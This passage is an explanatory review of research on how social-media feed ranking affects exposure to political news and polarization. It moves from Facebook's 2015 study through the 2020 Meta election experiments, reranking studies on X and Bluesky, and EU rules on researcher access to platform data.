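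Bakshy and colleagues' six-month study period included August 2014, but their method could not have detected what Tufekci described. Liberals probably shared most of the stories sympathetic to the protesters, so those stories would have counted as agreeable news for a liberal user. Hiding them would have raised the cross-cutting share of that user's feed and made the algorithm look more balanced.

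Pariser had a similar worry, that algorithms push down news about important public issues whichever side it favours. He thought the study gave some evidence for this, writing in the Gizmodo version that only 7 percent of what people click on is hard news. He appears to have misread the figure. According to the sentence that The Journalist's Resource quotes from the paper, users clicked on 7 percent of the available hard news. This doesn't show how much soft news they clicked on, so the study neither supports nor answers that part of the filter bubble argument.

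Tufekci argued again that algorithms reflect the priorities of the companies that build them in her May 2016 New York Times column, *The real bias built in at Facebook*. A month later, Facebook executives said they felt no responsibility to adjust the feed to show people opposing views, according to CNN's *Is Facebook an echo chamber?* (2016). Their position assumes that the company could adjust the feed this way. By then it had changed the signals its algorithm used in ways that might have helped the Ferguson posts. The algorithm had begun to count the time people spent looking at a story without clicking, and users could respond with "sad" or "angry" as well as "like".

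## What have later studies found, and who can check a feed?

Facebook kept changing its ranking algorithm after the study, and outsiders had little means of measuring the effects. Pariser pointed out in 2015 that nobody outside the company could reproduce the original result. Bakshy and colleagues released their code and aggregate data, so others could recheck the calculations, but Facebook did not release the records of what each user's friends had shared and what had appeared on each user's screen.

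In his commentary for *Science*, Lazer praised Facebook for publishing the research but warned that soon only the company's own researchers might be able to study Facebook. On 30 April 2015, a week before the study came out, the company had sharply cut the data that outside applications could collect about users, which helped privacy but reduced outside access. Lazer also noted that Facebook had announced three major changes to the feed on 21 April, well after the study's data ended. The changes were meant to favour friends a user cares about, who may also be the friends who share the user's politics. The study's ranking figures may therefore have been out of date by the time it was published. Lazer called for independent critics with data and technical skills, citing an article by Tufekci.

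### The 2020 election studies

Messing later worked on the access problem from inside Facebook. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he recalls being technical lead of Social Science One from 2018 to 2020. The project gave academics Facebook data under differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals. He came to think this approach was unsuitable for ground-breaking research. He and his colleague Annie Franco argued that academics and company researchers should work together, register their analyses in advance, and keep Facebook's communications and policy staff away from the results. Academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, used this model to study the 2020 US election.

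The closest successor to the 2015 study came out of that project: *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook*, by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023). They analysed aggregated data for 208 million US users, so their results did not depend on the minority who state their politics. They compared the political news that people could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with, and reported that ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. They also found that a substantial part of the news supply was consumed only by conservatives, with no equivalent for liberals. That part contained most of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers had identified.

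The researchers found that segregation increased at the ranking step when they treated each website as one source, but not overall when they scored each link separately. Their segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives get the same news, to 1, when they have none in common. It is the conservative share of the audience for the average item that conservatives see, minus the conservative share for the average item that liberals see.

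Suppose half of the links available to conservatives come from Fox News and half are conservative YouTube videos, while liberals have the same mix of MSNBC links and liberal YouTube videos. The two sides share no links, so the index for links is 1. But YouTube as a website has an evenly mixed audience, so the index for websites is only 0.5 (0.75 minus 0.25). If ranking then hides half of the YouTube links from everyone, two thirds of what each side sees comes from its own news channel, and the website index rises to 0.67. The link index stays at 1 because the two sides still share no links.

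Messing suspected that links to mixed sites might rank lower for reasons unrelated to politics, for instance because Facebook's own videos load better than YouTube's. In his letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) argued for trusting the link scores over the website scores, because González-Bailón and colleagues had warned that grouping by website understates segregation. He concluded that ranking had not increased segregation overall.

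González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue that the overall figure combined opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in links shared by users and by pages, but greatly reduced it in links shared in Facebook groups. They could not explain the difference. They also pointed out that a separate measure of how far news audiences cluster at the two political extremes rose after ranking, whichever way they grouped the news.

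Messing was right about the overall result, and the link scores don't fully support the study's abstract. But the 2015 study examined only what friends shared, and for those posts the small increase appeared again. Messing acknowledged the increase but called it a trace. With 208 million users, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the disagreement is about whether the effect is large enough to matter.

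Messing also noticed large changes since 2015 on the original measure. Liberals now seemed to see far more cross-cutting content and conservatives less. Ranking appeared to show conservatives more liberal content than their friends shared, whereas in 2015 it had shown them slightly less. He thought one reason might be that conservative posts broke Facebook's rules more often and so ranked lower.

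The same project also compared feeds with and without ranking, as Roth had called for. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, assigned some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. The Facebook part covered about 23,000 people. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

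Both sides of the exchange in *Science* cited this experiment. Messing pointed out that the ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed. González-Bailón and Lazer answered that the ranked feed contained more like-minded content in general. Both can be true, because the general figure includes holiday photos and family news from friends who share a user's politics. Political posts are the more relevant measure in a dispute about opposing news, and the results for those posts support Messing's point.

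### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during that experiment, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The changes were meant to reduce the spread of voter-fraud claims and untrustworthy news after the election on 3 November 2020. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between the election and early March 2021.

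Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and 51 of its 91 days came after the emergency changes began to take effect. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent on each of those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the difference between the feeds without them would have been about 32 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that ranking would still have reduced such content, though by less than Guess and colleagues reported.

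The researchers had registered their plans in advance, as Messing had recommended. That committed the academics to a method but did not stop Meta from changing the product they were testing. Bagchi and colleagues noted that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms, and that the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. They warned that a company could conceivably improve its feed while it knew researchers were watching, though they did not accuse Meta of this. The episode supports Tufekci's objection to treating the algorithm as a natural phenomenon.

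Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might produce different results. In September 2024, *Science* published Bagchi and colleagues' criticism as a letter, with an editorial about it. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, wanted readers of the paper to know about the concerns, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal also published a correction, Guess (2024), to the paper on 6 December.

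### Testing a feed without its owner's help

Ten years after Lazer's warning, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) that platforms “hold the sole power to study the effects of feed-ranking algorithms”. They got around this with a browser extension that intercepts a user's feed on X, formerly Twitter, and sends it to a server that reorders the posts before the user sees them.

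The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports an experiment on 1,256 people during that year's presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week with those posts moved down in their feeds, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. A separate group who saw more of the posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be close to zero.

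*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months, with 9,386 people. Some algorithms moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one added news from a range of reliable outlets. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Still, it suggests that the null result from a chronological feed, which removes ranking but not hostile posts, does not hold for every alternative design.

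Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran automated Twitter accounts during the 2022 midterm elections and collected the first 50 posts from the ranked and chronological feeds twice a day. The 18 accounts they analysed never liked or posted anything, so their reactions could not influence the ranking. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), ranking shifted the average author shown in the feed about 0.12 to the right. As in the 2015 figures, the follow network mattered far more than ranking, with a difference of about 1.54 between accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

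Half of the accounts followed people Twitter suggested, and the other half followed people their existing contacts had reposted. In an earlier analysis, Duskin's team found that the networks built from Twitter's suggestions were less politically uniform. This is better evidence about recommendations than the Tumblr research Roth cited, though it also concerns accounts that people follow rather than friends.

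The same data show how much a measure of political balance can miss. Duskin and colleagues counted 2,412 links to other websites in about 12,500 posts in the chronological feeds of left-leaning accounts, and 157 in about 13,100 posts in the ranked feeds. A study like Facebook's could find no bias if ranking removed both sides' news equally.

Clicks may also be a poor measure of what people want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users and had the users rate them in random order. The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological ones (each by 0.24 standard deviations), and they made people feel worse about the other side. People did not prefer the political posts that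 ranking had selected, which weakens the case for treating a click as the user's choice, as the 2015 study did. But a feed built from the posts people said they wanted was less hostile and possibly more one-sided, so people might avoid opposing views even with full control over their feeds.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed these feeds and found that the chronological ones divided people more by party than the ranked ones did. Ranking showed both sides more of the same few accounts, which is almost the opposite of a filter bubble. It also gave the platform's owner, Elon Musk, a serious form of influence, since in a politically balanced group of 376 participants his account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

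The clearest evidence that ranking changes users' later choices comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 people to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Those who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted about 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on current issues and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people in the other direction had no detectable effect on their views or on the accounts they followed. The researchers found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties in either direction.

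The new accounts people followed while using the ranked feed also affected what appeared in their chronological feeds. Among people who had started with a chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one ended up with about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not switched. Turning ranking off therefore leaves in place a network that ranking helped to build, which may be why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. The large network effect that Duskin and colleagues found can also include some past influence from ranking. This explanation for Guess and colleagues' result is plausible but not proven. Only 24 percent of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, and people who deliberately turn ranking off may react to it differently from everyone else.

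### What an audit needs

To measure what ranking removes, an auditor must compare what a user could have seen with what the feed showed. Outsiders usually have only part of this information. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full supply of posts, so to add hostile posts to a participant's feed, they took them from other participants' feeds. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 Facebook users for lists of the pages and groups they followed and collected 193 million posts from a sample of those sources, but they could not see which posts had reached anyone's feed. They relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, which the company shut down in August 2024.

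The auditor also needs to know each post's position in the feed, and isolating the effect of placement would require randomly swapping some posts. With a dated log of changes to the algorithm, Guess and colleagues could have compared results before and after the emergency measures.

Random assignment shows what ranking causes, but Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that trials should begin before ranking has shaped a person's network, perhaps with new accounts. Even then, a trial may miss effects on society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such trials suit outcomes each person experiences separately, but are poorly suited to studying polarization across a society. If ranking encourages politicians to post angrier messages, for example, people in the control group will see those messages too. Stray and colleagues expect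 their algorithms to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who post would then have different incentives.

Sampling is also a problem for independent researchers. About 77 percent of Milli and colleagues' participants leaned left, and 62 percent of Stray and colleagues' were Democrats or leaned Democratic. A platform can draw a random sample from all its users, while outsiders generally have to recruit volunteers who will install software. In either case, readers need to know how many people each requirement for inclusion excluded.

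Working independently of the platform, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. A platform can make independent testing easier, as Bluesky does by allowing custom feeds. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling?*, researchers randomly gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One favoured posts that got the most engagement, one was redesigned to reduce the influence of politically extreme accounts, and one was chronological. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesigned feed reduced toxic political content without making the platform less enjoyable.

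### Access under European law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that very large platforms and search engines once shared only voluntarily. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, but for internal data, a national regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers." According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

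The European Commission adopted detailed rules on access to internal data on 2 July 2025, as it announced in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025), and opened an online portal for applications. Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where Meta and X have their European headquarters, said in *European Commission adopts Delegated Act on Data Access* that it planned to accept applications once the rules took effect that autumn. By April 2026, it was telling applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

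Platforms can still resist requests for data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that when a company objects to a request, researchers and regulators have little opportunity to check its reasons, and that the company's published inventory of data need not be complete. In December 2025, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* described significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce the law. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, its decision to fine X €120 million set limits on how platforms can restrict researchers' access.

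The rules could help with the missing inventory and positions, if regulators approve requests for them. They are less promising for the other parts of an audit. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a summary by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists change logs among the documents that must accompany data, but these logs record changes to the data rather than to the ranking algorithm. The law is meant for studying risks in the European Union, so it gives researchers no clear right to the American records needed to repeat the 2015 study. Access to data also does not let outsiders assign users to different feeds.
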